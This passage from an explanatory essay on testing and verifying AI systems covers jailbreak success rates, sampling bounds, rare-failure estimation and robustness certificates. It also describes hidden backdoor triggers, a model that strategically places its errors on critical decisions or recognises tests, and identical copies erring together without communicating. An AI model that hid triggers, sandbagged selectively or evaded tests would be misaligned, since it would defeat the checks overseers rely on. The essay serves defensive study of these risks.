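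Nathaniel Li and colleagues found the opposite in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). People succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. Part of the human advantage may have come from the format, because people could hold long conversations while those automated attacks used a single message. Programs can now hold long conversations too, and in Amazon's contest they did better when they started with innocent requests and introduced the malicious aim gradually.

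Large red-teaming exercises can combine human and automated work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which people attacked AI agents built on 22 frontier models. AI systems judged each attack first, and human experts reviewed appeals.

A company with a new coding assistant should probably start with human red-teamers, because nobody yet knows which failures to measure. If they find that the assistant sometimes leaves passwords in the code it writes, adversarial testing can then check thousands of requests for that flaw and repeat the check after every update. Constrained search is worth the extra effort if customers install any program that passes their tests, because the company then needs to know how dangerous a passing program can be.

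Worst-case design is useful when the company has to choose among several safeguards and can list the attacks they must withstand. But if the list contains only attacks that people have already tried, the safeguard with the best worst case may still fail against a new one.

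## What does testing on random samples guarantee?

A tester who can't check every case can draw some at random and keep the worst one. Engineers studied this method in the 1990s to learn how badly a control system could behave when they knew features such as a vehicle's load only approximately. In *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (1997), Tempo, Bai and Dabbene worked out how many samples are enough, which was far fewer than in classical results.

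A case drawn at random from the sampling distribution has a 99% chance of missing the most harmful 1% of cases, so N independent cases all miss it with probability 0.99^N. At N = 299, that probability drops just below 5%. A tester who draws 299 cases can therefore be 95% confident that at least one comes from the most harmful 1%, which means that no more than 1% of the distribution is worse than the worst case drawn.

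In general, a tester who wants confidence 1 − δ that at most a share ε of the distribution is worse needs (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, or:

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

This ε is a share of cases. It has nothing to do with the performance tolerance, which happens to have the same symbol.

| Share that may be worse (ε) | Cases at 95% confidence | Cases at 99% confidence | Most that could be worse in a billion |
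|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 100 million |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1 million |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | 1,000 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more cases, but dividing the share by ten takes ten times as many.

The same calculation applies to a test that finds no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation that tested a version of OpenAI's o4-mini for misgrading, among other behaviours, and found no cases of it in 2,800 runs. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.11%, or about 1,070 failures in a million runs.

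### Why the size of the space doesn't matter

The number of cases needed doesn't depend on the length of the text, the size of the vocabulary or the number of possible inputs. The tester is estimating a share, so 299 cases are enough whether the inputs have 20 tokens or 20,000, much as an opinion poll needs about as many people in a large country as in a small one. Random sampling also doesn't need the conditions on harm that greedy search needs for its guarantee.

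Deployed models process billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. At a billion a day, up to 1,000 queries a day could still be worse than anything in a test of three million cases. The formula also doesn't limit how much worse they are. If the worst case in the test had a harm of 2 out of 10, all 1,000 could have a harm of 10.

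The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu made a case for the uniform distribution, which gives every possibility equal weight. That may suit a load between 0 and 500 kilograms, but it is a poor choice for text. Nearly all uniformly drawn token sequences are gibberish, so a failure on ordinary sentences would have almost no weight. A tester can draw from real user requests instead, but the guarantee then covers only users who resemble those in the sample, not an attacker who deliberately looks for the worst cases.

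Testing 299 cases is enough only for a single system chosen before the test. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 versions of a model on 299 cases, and every version fails on 1% of inputs. About 50 versions would pass without a failure by luck, and the developer might release one of them. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) shows that, for finite families of designs, the number of cases needed to account for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions. If the chosen version has no failures, 986 cases are enough when choosing among 1,000 versions, and 1,673 when choosing among a million.

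### Adding the performance limit

In a constrained search, only cases inside the good region count. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) shows that the formula still holds if N is the number of sampled cases inside the region and ε is a share of that region. The tester can draw from the whole space and discard any cases that fail the standard.

If one draw in 1,000 is good, finding 299 good cases takes about 299,000 draws. A tester who stopped after 299 draws would have a 74% chance of having seen no good cases. Reducing ε to one in a million would take about three billion draws.

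This is more practical when the performance test is easy to run, because all 299,000 candidates need one, while only the 299 that pass need a harm test. For AI-written programs, ordinary tests take far less work than an expert security review, so the total work may be manageable. Judging 299,000 pieces of research advice would be much harder.

Even then, the tester has only limited the share of bad cases, and someone who can choose can still pick one. Suppose 1,000 programs pass, and two of them have a back door. A tester who draws 299 times at random from these programs has a 55% chance of missing both. The guarantee is still correct, because only 0.2% of the programs have a back door, which is less than 1%. But a contractor who knows which two have the back door can deliver one of them every time.

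### What biased sampling saves and spoils

The tester can save draws with a generator that aims for the good region. If half of its output falls in that region, 299 good cases take about 600 draws instead of 299,000. Any failure found this way is real, but ε is now a share of the generator's output. If the generator rarely produces Finnish requests, failures on them barely count, even if many users write in Finnish.

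Importance sampling corrects for the bias. If case x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the biased one, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. A failure that the biased sampler makes a thousand times more common therefore counts as a thousandth. The estimate is right on average, as long as the biased sampler can produce every failure that the original can.

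That condition is easy to meet and doesn't guarantee much. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each once in 100,000 replies. A biased sampler produces the first failure in 10% of its draws and the second in one in ten million. In 1,000 draws, the tester sees about 100 failures of the first kind, each counting as 0.0001, and estimates a rate of one in 100,000, half the true rate. The second kind has a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing. If it did, it would count as 100 and raise the estimate to about 10%, 5,000 times the true rate. The average over endless repetitions is correct, but almost every individual estimate is too low.

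*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage. It can occur even when the sampler finds many failures, because they may all be of the kind that the sampler favours.

### Rare replies to a single request

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a request can get thousands of safe replies and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

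Angell and colleagues then tried to estimate these probabilities from fewer samples. They drew replies from an altered version of each model that does harm more often, and reweighted the results. They had to limit the alteration because a model altered too much fails in different ways from the original. The estimates generally matched direct counts and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimated probability of a harmful reply. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, but for the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 1.5 in 1,000. Direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harm sooner. It could not confirm the estimate of 5 in a trillion, which may have been too low because of under-coverage.

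Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the AI judge makes mistakes, and these matter even more when failures are this rare. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would be impossible to tell a true failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. They trained the altered model to produce the event more often, and limited the training when the weights p(x)/q(x) became unstable. Their tests covered more than 300 artificial events with independently estimated probabilities. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. However, the models were small, and the stability check uses only the weights of replies that the sampler has produced, so it can't reveal a kind of failure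 that the sampler never produced.

Reichherzer and colleagues added extrapolation. In their main example, a model had been trained to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing, and a failure was an ordinary, leaky comparison. They made a series of altered models in which this failure became steadily more common. At one point in the series, 124 of 1,024 replies failed. They used the token probabilities of those failures to estimate how fast the failure rate was changing at that point, then extended a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the trained model to estimate its failure rate.

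Extrapolation assumes that the slope stays about the same along the whole line, which was 5.5 steps long in the example. The estimate would be 1.7 failures in 100,000 if the rate fell fivefold per step, and 0.6 in 100,000 if it fell sixfold. Still, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Reweighting was sometimes far off when failures took several forms, as in the example with two kinds of failure, but extrapolation avoided the largest errors.

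### Rare requests

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied failures that depend on the input. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes tests of methods for estimating how often random inputs make very small language models output a particular token. The models always output the likeliest token, and the true frequencies were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had a budget of roughly 65,000 runs, so direct sampling would nearly always have found no such inputs.

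Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and then reweights them. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find any. It records the numbers inside the model just before the output, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,000 records, this gives more than four billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

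Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation on average, but the ranking depended on the inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which reports the full results, found that extrapolation beat one of the two importance samplers on fragments of Python code.

ARC is nevertheless more interested in extrapolation, because a failing input may be impossible to find. Nobody knows how to find an input that makes the hash function SHA-256 produce a chosen output, but the probability that a random input does so is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Christiano's trigger, the factors of RSA-2048, poses a similar problem. ARC hopes that such estimates could one day expose a model that behaves well only during training. For that, the tester would need a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every situation in later use at least a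 tiny probability.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated ARC's tests and judged importance sampling less favorably. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so it returned an estimate of zero. The original scoring had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. ARC's extrapolation tended to overestimate.

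Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages. If each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance given the one before, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance, and a tester can estimate each stage's probability from a modest sample. The stages consist of activations, so the result depends on a fitted distribution of activations, and some extreme activations may not correspond to any text. The method was usually more accurate than ARC's extrapolation when over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, but ARC's did better when underestimates were penalized much more. Parulekar and Liu say that their method is "not a formal safety-certification method".

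### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones and colleagues tried to predict the worst query in a large deployment from a small test. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and studied how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

Suppose the highest probability of a behaviour is 10^−8 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000. If the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be 10^−2 among 10,000 queries and 10^−1 among 100,000. A behaviour that never appeared in the test would then occur in about one in ten replies to the worst of those 100,000 queries.

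The forecast assumes that this pattern continues beyond the largest value in the test. Jones and colleagues fitted it to only the ten highest values, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast. In their tests on requests for dangerous information, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, were too low 72% of the time.

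The forecasts never spanned more than three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would not hold if attackers adapt.

### When a system chooses where to fail

Even a perfect estimate of how often a system fails does not show where it fails. UK AISI's alignment team raises this problem in its research agenda. Learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε and treats the remaining failures as random, but in the worst case for safety, a model "could strategically control the failures".

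Suppose an AI makes a million decisions and gets 100 of them wrong, so its error rate ε is one in 10,000. Suppose also that 100 of the million decisions are critical, such as whether to approve a change to the code that protects a company's servers. If the errors fall at random, there is only about a 1% chance that any critical decision is wrong. If the AI chooses where they fall, all 100 critical decisions can be wrong. The error rate is the same in both cases, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't distinguish them.

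The tester could sample critical decisions separately. If all 299 sampled decisions turned out well, the failure rate among critical decisions would be at most 1%, with 95% confidence. But the tester has to know which decisions are critical and make tests that the AI can't distinguish from real use. If the AI recognises the tests, they come from a different distribution than real use, so the guarantee doesn't apply there.

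UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single output determines the result. This works very well for random errors. If five copies of an AI each err independently on 1% of decisions, the majority is wrong only about once in 100,000 decisions. But if all five choose the same decisions to get wrong, the majority is wrong 1% of the time. They wouldn't need to communicate to do this, since identical copies may make the same choice when they see the same case.

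A reply in the comments on the agenda describes a stricter way to handle human errors in debate, where AI systems argue and people settle disputed points. The approach assumes that people answer an unknown share ε of questions wrongly. It then checks whether an adversary who picked those questions could reverse the conclusion, and reports uncertainty if so.

Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 answers, of which up to ten may be wrong. If the majority decides and 600 answers support the conclusion, ten errors can't reverse it. But if the conclusion is that a program has no back door, and each answer clears one part of the code, a single wrong answer can be enough to miss one. Guaranteeing that no answer is wrong would require a proof that covers every case, which no number of random samples can provide.

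## When can a worst case be proved, and when is that out of reach?

A proof can cover every case without checking each one if the system has enough structure. For example, if each word in a 20-word film review can stay as it is or change to one of eight near-synonyms, there are 9^20, or about 10^19, versions. If a classifier gives each word a score and adds up the scores, changing one word doesn't affect the other words' scores, so a tester can find the most damaging choice for each word separately. This takes nine evaluations per word, or 180 in total, and gives the exact worst case.

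The shortcut fails when words interact, as "not" and "good" do. In those cases, researchers usually settle for a certificate, which proves that the harm can't exceed some limit but may leave the exact worst case unknown.

### Interval bounds

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues certified small neural networks by tracking ranges of values. A network turns each word into a list of numbers. For each number, their program records the lowest and highest values across the word and its permitted substitutes. It then works out the lowest and highest values each unit in the next layer could take, and continues layer by layer to the output. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 3, its value must lie between −3 and 1. If even the least favourable output in the final range gives the right label,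 no combination of permitted swaps can change the label.

The ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose two units always have the same value, between 0 and 1, and a third unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the program treats the two ranges as independent and gets −1 to 1. If every layer made the range twice as wide as necessary, it would be 1,024 times as wide as necessary after ten layers. Certificates are still correct when the ranges are too wide, but a safe network can be impossible to certify.

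Jia and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to keep their ranges narrow. They tested them on film reviews with a median of 10^31 permitted versions each. The table gives the share of reviews that one kind of network classified correctly after an evolutionary search had tried to fool it, and the share for which they could prove that no permitted version would fool it:

| Training | Correct after the search | Proved correct |
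|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, plus randomly altered reviews | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Training for narrow ranges | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share lies between the two figures in each row. In the last row, the figures are almost equal, so a stronger search could find very little more. In the second row, the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took over three hours. However, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

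A network would also be safe from synonym swaps if it treated all near-synonyms as one word. Jia and colleagues considered this, but near-synonyms form long chains, so 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would have merged into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Depth is the main obstacle to using interval bounds on larger models. Jia and colleagues got weaker results from networks that process a text word by word, because the excess width of the bounds builds up with each word. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the bounds widen exponentially with the number of layers.

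### Certificates from random masking

Another method needs no access to the model's internals. It hides all but k of a text's n words at random, runs the classifier on the result, and repeats this many times. The final answer is the most common label.

Suppose an attacker changes d words. Whenever all of the changed words are hidden, the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen before, so its vote stays the same. The attacker can influence only the maskings that leave a changed word visible, so the share of votes for any label can shift by at most:

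1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. If the program shows two words out of 20, there are 190 possible pairs. An attacker who changes three words leaves 136 pairs unaffected, so a label's share of the vote can shift by at most 1 − 136/190, or 0.284. If the right label had 0.8 of the vote, it keeps at least 0.516, which is still a majority. With four changes, only 120 pairs are unaffected and its share could fall to 0.432, so the certificate covers three changes but not four.

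This one calculation covers every way to change three of the 20 words, whatever the new words are. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 1.4 × 10^17 such changes.

In return, the classifier must be right 80% of the time when given only two words. If it were given ten, changing one word would affect half of the maskings, and even a unanimous vote couldn't certify the prediction against a single changed word.

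Longer texts have too many maskings to try, so the program estimates the vote from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. The estimate needs to be precise. If 800 of 1,000 sampled maskings gave the right label, the true vote could be as low as about 0.78 at 95% confidence. That would be too low to certify three changes, which could shift the vote by 0.284.

The certificate also proves only that the predicted label stays the same, even when it should change because an attacker replaced "good" with "terrible" and made the review negative.

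### The largest models certified in 2025 and 2026

The most capable model with a published certificate from these two years appears to be GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used it to detect harmful requests. The researchers replaced random tokens with others from the vocabulary instead of masking them, and averaged the detector's verdicts. On a standard set of harmful requests, the certificates covered changes to 2.02 tokens on average. A detector based on the much smaller Llama 3 8B averaged 6.41, but in that setting the attacker could change only tokens within a padded region of the input.

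A calculation shows why these numbers are so small. Chen and colleagues also analyse a version that masks each token independently with probability β. Changing d tokens can then lower the vote by at most 1 − β^d. The attack strings in their tests were 20 tokens long. To keep a majority after 20 changes, β would have to be above 0.966 even if the original vote were unanimous, so the detector would have to recognise a harmful request from about 3% of its tokens.

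A better calculation wouldn't help much. Chen and colleagues prove that their limit is the best possible for anyone who knows only the vote on the original text, because some detector with exactly that vote would fall to the limit. To certify more, a tester needs more information about the model or a method of random replacement that gives a stronger guarantee.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certified ChatGPT-3.5 against changes to an average of 1.58 words in short film reviews, 3.51 in news articles and 1.16 in school maths problems. The certificates apply to inputs that a language model has already shortened by removing the less important words. Plain masking of the same shortened inputs gave averages of 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. *CluCERT* also multiplies the possible shift by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how stable the model's predictions are when synonyms replace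 the hidden words. A γ below 1 makes the certified number larger, but using it means assuming something about how the model reacts to the attacker's changes, which is what the certificate was supposed to prove.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the approach to inputs that combine text with continuous data. The text part of the calculation depends only on how many tokens change, so the program doesn't have to search for the worst token changes.

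All of these certificates concern a label, an alarm or a short answer, and they cover small changes to one input. Chen and colleagues describe how the same mathematics could certify that a model's full replies are safe, but expect this to be difficult in practice. None of this work comes close to certifying a chatbot's replies to every prompt a user might write.

### Adding the performance limit

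These methods limit the harm over a whole set of inputs. A constrained search needs a limit for the good region only, and a method called weak duality provides one. Let τ (tau) be the performance standard and λ (lambda) any number that isn't negative. Then:

constrained worst case ≤ max over all x of [ D(x) + λ(P(x) − τ) ]

If x meets the standard, P(x) − τ is zero or more, so the extra term can't make its total lower than D(x). The maximum total over all candidates is therefore at least as high as the harm of every candidate that meets the standard. Every λ gives a valid upper limit on that harm, so the tester can try several and keep the lowest limit.

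For the buyer's five candidates and a standard of 90, the results are:

| λ | Limit on harm | Candidate with the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | E |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | D |
| 0.088 | 6.35 | B and D tie |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | B |

The lowest limit is 6.35, while the true constrained worst case is 6. A contractor who delivered B 88% of the time and D 12% of the time would cause an average harm of 6.35, with an average performance of 90. This contractor would fail if every delivery had to pass. But if only the average has to meet the standard, as in Pfau and Irving's description of an AI that chooses among good answers, 6.35 is the exact worst case.

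The difficult part is finding the maximum over all x, but this is easy if harm and performance both add up word by word, because the tester can again choose the worst option at each position separately. Searching the 10^19 versions of the review then takes 180 evaluations, after which the tester can try as many values of λ as needed. If each swap also reduces performance by a whole number of points out of 100, a program can find the exact constrained worst case by going through the words in order and recording the greatest harm possible for each total loss from 0 to 100. This takes about 20 × 9 × 101, or 18,000, steps.

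For a neural network, interval bounds can supply an upper limit on the maximum if they aren't too wide. An ordinary search may miss the maximum, so its best result can't serve as an upper limit. Greedy search does give one when its 63% guarantee applies. If it finds a harm of 5, the true worst case can't be above 5/0.63, or about 7.9.

### Why exact verification can take too long

Exact methods avoid the excess width of interval bounds, but they can be extremely slow. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which are "on" when they pass a positive number through and "off" when they replace a negative one with zero. If the tester knows which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations. But 300 units have 2^300, or about 10^90, possible combinations of on and off. Exact methods can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the time they need still grows exponentially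 with the number of units.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a claimed bad input. But as with the NP-hard problem of choosing the best swaps, nobody knows a method that is always fast at finding a bad input or proving there is none, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a newer result that checking is in an even harder class for simplified versions of transformers, the type of network behind language models.

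These theorems concern the hardest networks of each kind. As Großmann acknowledges, they don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Jia and colleagues certified most of their film reviews in seconds because they had trained the network to be easy to certify.

### One bad input among many

A different limit applies to testers who can run a model but can't look inside it. Suppose exactly one of M inputs triggers a harmful reply, each input is equally likely to be the one, and the other replies contain no clues. A tester who tries q different inputs finds it with probability q/M. If the inputs are 10^19 versions of a review, a billion tries have a one in ten billion chance of finding it. A cleverer order of tests wouldn't help, because after each miss the remaining inputs are still equally likely. Sampling avoids this problem only because it aims to bound the share of bad inputs,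 and one bad input in 10^19 barely changes that share.

The limit holds only when testing other inputs gives no clue about where a harmful one is. In practice, inputs that resemble a harmful one often do some harm too, which is why the search methods described earlier beat random guessing. The limit also doesn't apply to a tester who can read the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

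### Triggers that nobody can detect

Sometimes even access to a model's weights doesn't help a tester find the worst case. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), showed how a dishonest trainer could hide a trigger in a model. Their first method uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to notice any difference, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

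A tester who could read the model might notice the part that checks signatures. The second method therefore hides the trigger in the random numbers that some simple networks use in their first layer. Even a tester with the weights and the training data can't tell such a network from one without a trigger. The proof of this requires a stronger assumption, that certain statistical problems are hard, and it covers only a few simple kinds of network.

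The result also limits certificates. If a fast method certified the honest networks and never certified one with a trigger, its verdicts would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. A fast certifier that never approves a network with a trigger must therefore reject the honest ones too. The theorem leaves open whether developers could train other networks that a certifier can approve. It also assumes that the trainer hides the trigger on purpose. A bad context that arises by accident during training may be easier to find.

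*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, studies when a defender can win a game against an attacker. The attacker gets a function and a randomly chosen trigger, then changes the function's output on the trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input, but doesn't have to find it in advance.

If the suspect function belongs to a class that is easy to learn from examples, the defender can detect a trigger by running the function on random inputs, training a new copy on the results, and comparing the two on each input that arrives. The random inputs almost certainly miss the trigger, so when the trigger arrives, the copy will usually give the normal answer and disagree with the original.

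Christiano and colleagues also show that defence can be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. But they prove that no efficient defence works for general programs of moderate size, if programs can be scrambled thoroughly enough to hide how they work. Neither result settles whether large neural networks can be defended efficiently. The guarantee also assumes a random trigger, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses a convenient one, such as a date.

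### Do these limits make verification impossible?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 claim that nobody can verify whether an advanced AI is aligned. Their theorems mostly rule out a procedure that would work for every possible system, but a developer usually needs a proof for just one system.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can have all three of these properties over an unlimited range of inputs:

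- It never certifies a misaligned system.
- It never rejects an aligned one.
- It always finishes in a reasonable time.

Agarwal also shows that any two of these properties can be achieved together. Interval bounds have the first and third because they are fast and never approve a bad network, but they reject many good ones. A developer can accept those rejections if at least one useful system passes.

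Part of the argument relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. People can still write a particular program and prove it correct, as they routinely do for sorting methods. Agarwal also notes that deployed language models have limited memory and numerical precision, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. For these models, the relevant obstacle is that exact verification is difficult.

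The rest of the argument is about the number of tests. Agarwal's example is a classifier that answers 1 for numbers above a threshold θ and 0 for the rest, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A tester who never tries a number between 0.04 and 0.06 can't tell an aligned classifier with θ = 0.04 from a misaligned one with θ = 0.06. But a tester who can read the classifier could look up θ, and even one who can't could tell the two apart by trying 0.05. Agarwal's general proof prevents this by placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the tester has chosen the tests, so it applies to testers who can't see inside the system and don't know where the boundary is.

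Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, responds to the objection that real computers are finite. Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that a system can in principle be checked exhaustively if it always stops and has a finite set of inputs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for one fixed system at one moment, although the check may take impossibly long. But Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system able to rewrite itself could turn into any of endlessly many others, and that no program can decide in general whether safety will survive the next change.

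This is a good reason not to rely on an old certificate after an update. But a developer doesn't have to predict every possible update, because a rule could block each new version until somebody has proved it safe. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though Gumbau Mezquita counts such a restriction as a sacrifice of generality, and it might well slow development a lot.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the strongest claim, that perfectly safe machine learning is logically impossible. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules they want a system to follow, yet making it safe would require examples that only such a list could supply. This is a serious problem for a goal as vague as "avoid harm", but it doesn't apply to every safety property. Jia and colleagues, for example, used one rule about permitted swaps to define all 10^31 versions of a typical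 review, so they didn't have to list them.

Yao also claims that checking safety is coNP-complete, which means, roughly, that a single bad input can quickly prove a system unsafe, but there may be no short proof that a system is safe. The result assumes an architecture flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs, and a standard of safety that allows no catastrophe on any input. Under those assumptions, some systems will be very hard to check, but others are easy, such as a model that refuses every request. Because the theorem is about the hardest cases, it leaves open whether a model can be both capable and easy to check. When the paper appeared, a computer-checked version of its main proofs was still in progress.

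Großmann takes a more moderate position, accepting that developers can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions but denying that they can guarantee alignment wherever people might use an AI. One proposed alternative combines a model of the world, a precise definition of safety and a program that checks the AI against both. Großmann points out that the guarantee would be only as good as the model and the definition.

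In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) concludes from a related impossibility result that oversight should concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety. This is because rare and severe failures get too little attention when there are many possible situations and samples are limited.

A company may be unable to prove that a coding assistant will never try to delete the company's backups, but it may be able to prove that a small program between the assistant and the storage system rejects every delete command. That proof covers anything the assistant might write, but it doesn't cover overwriting the backups with empty files unless the program's rule includes that too.
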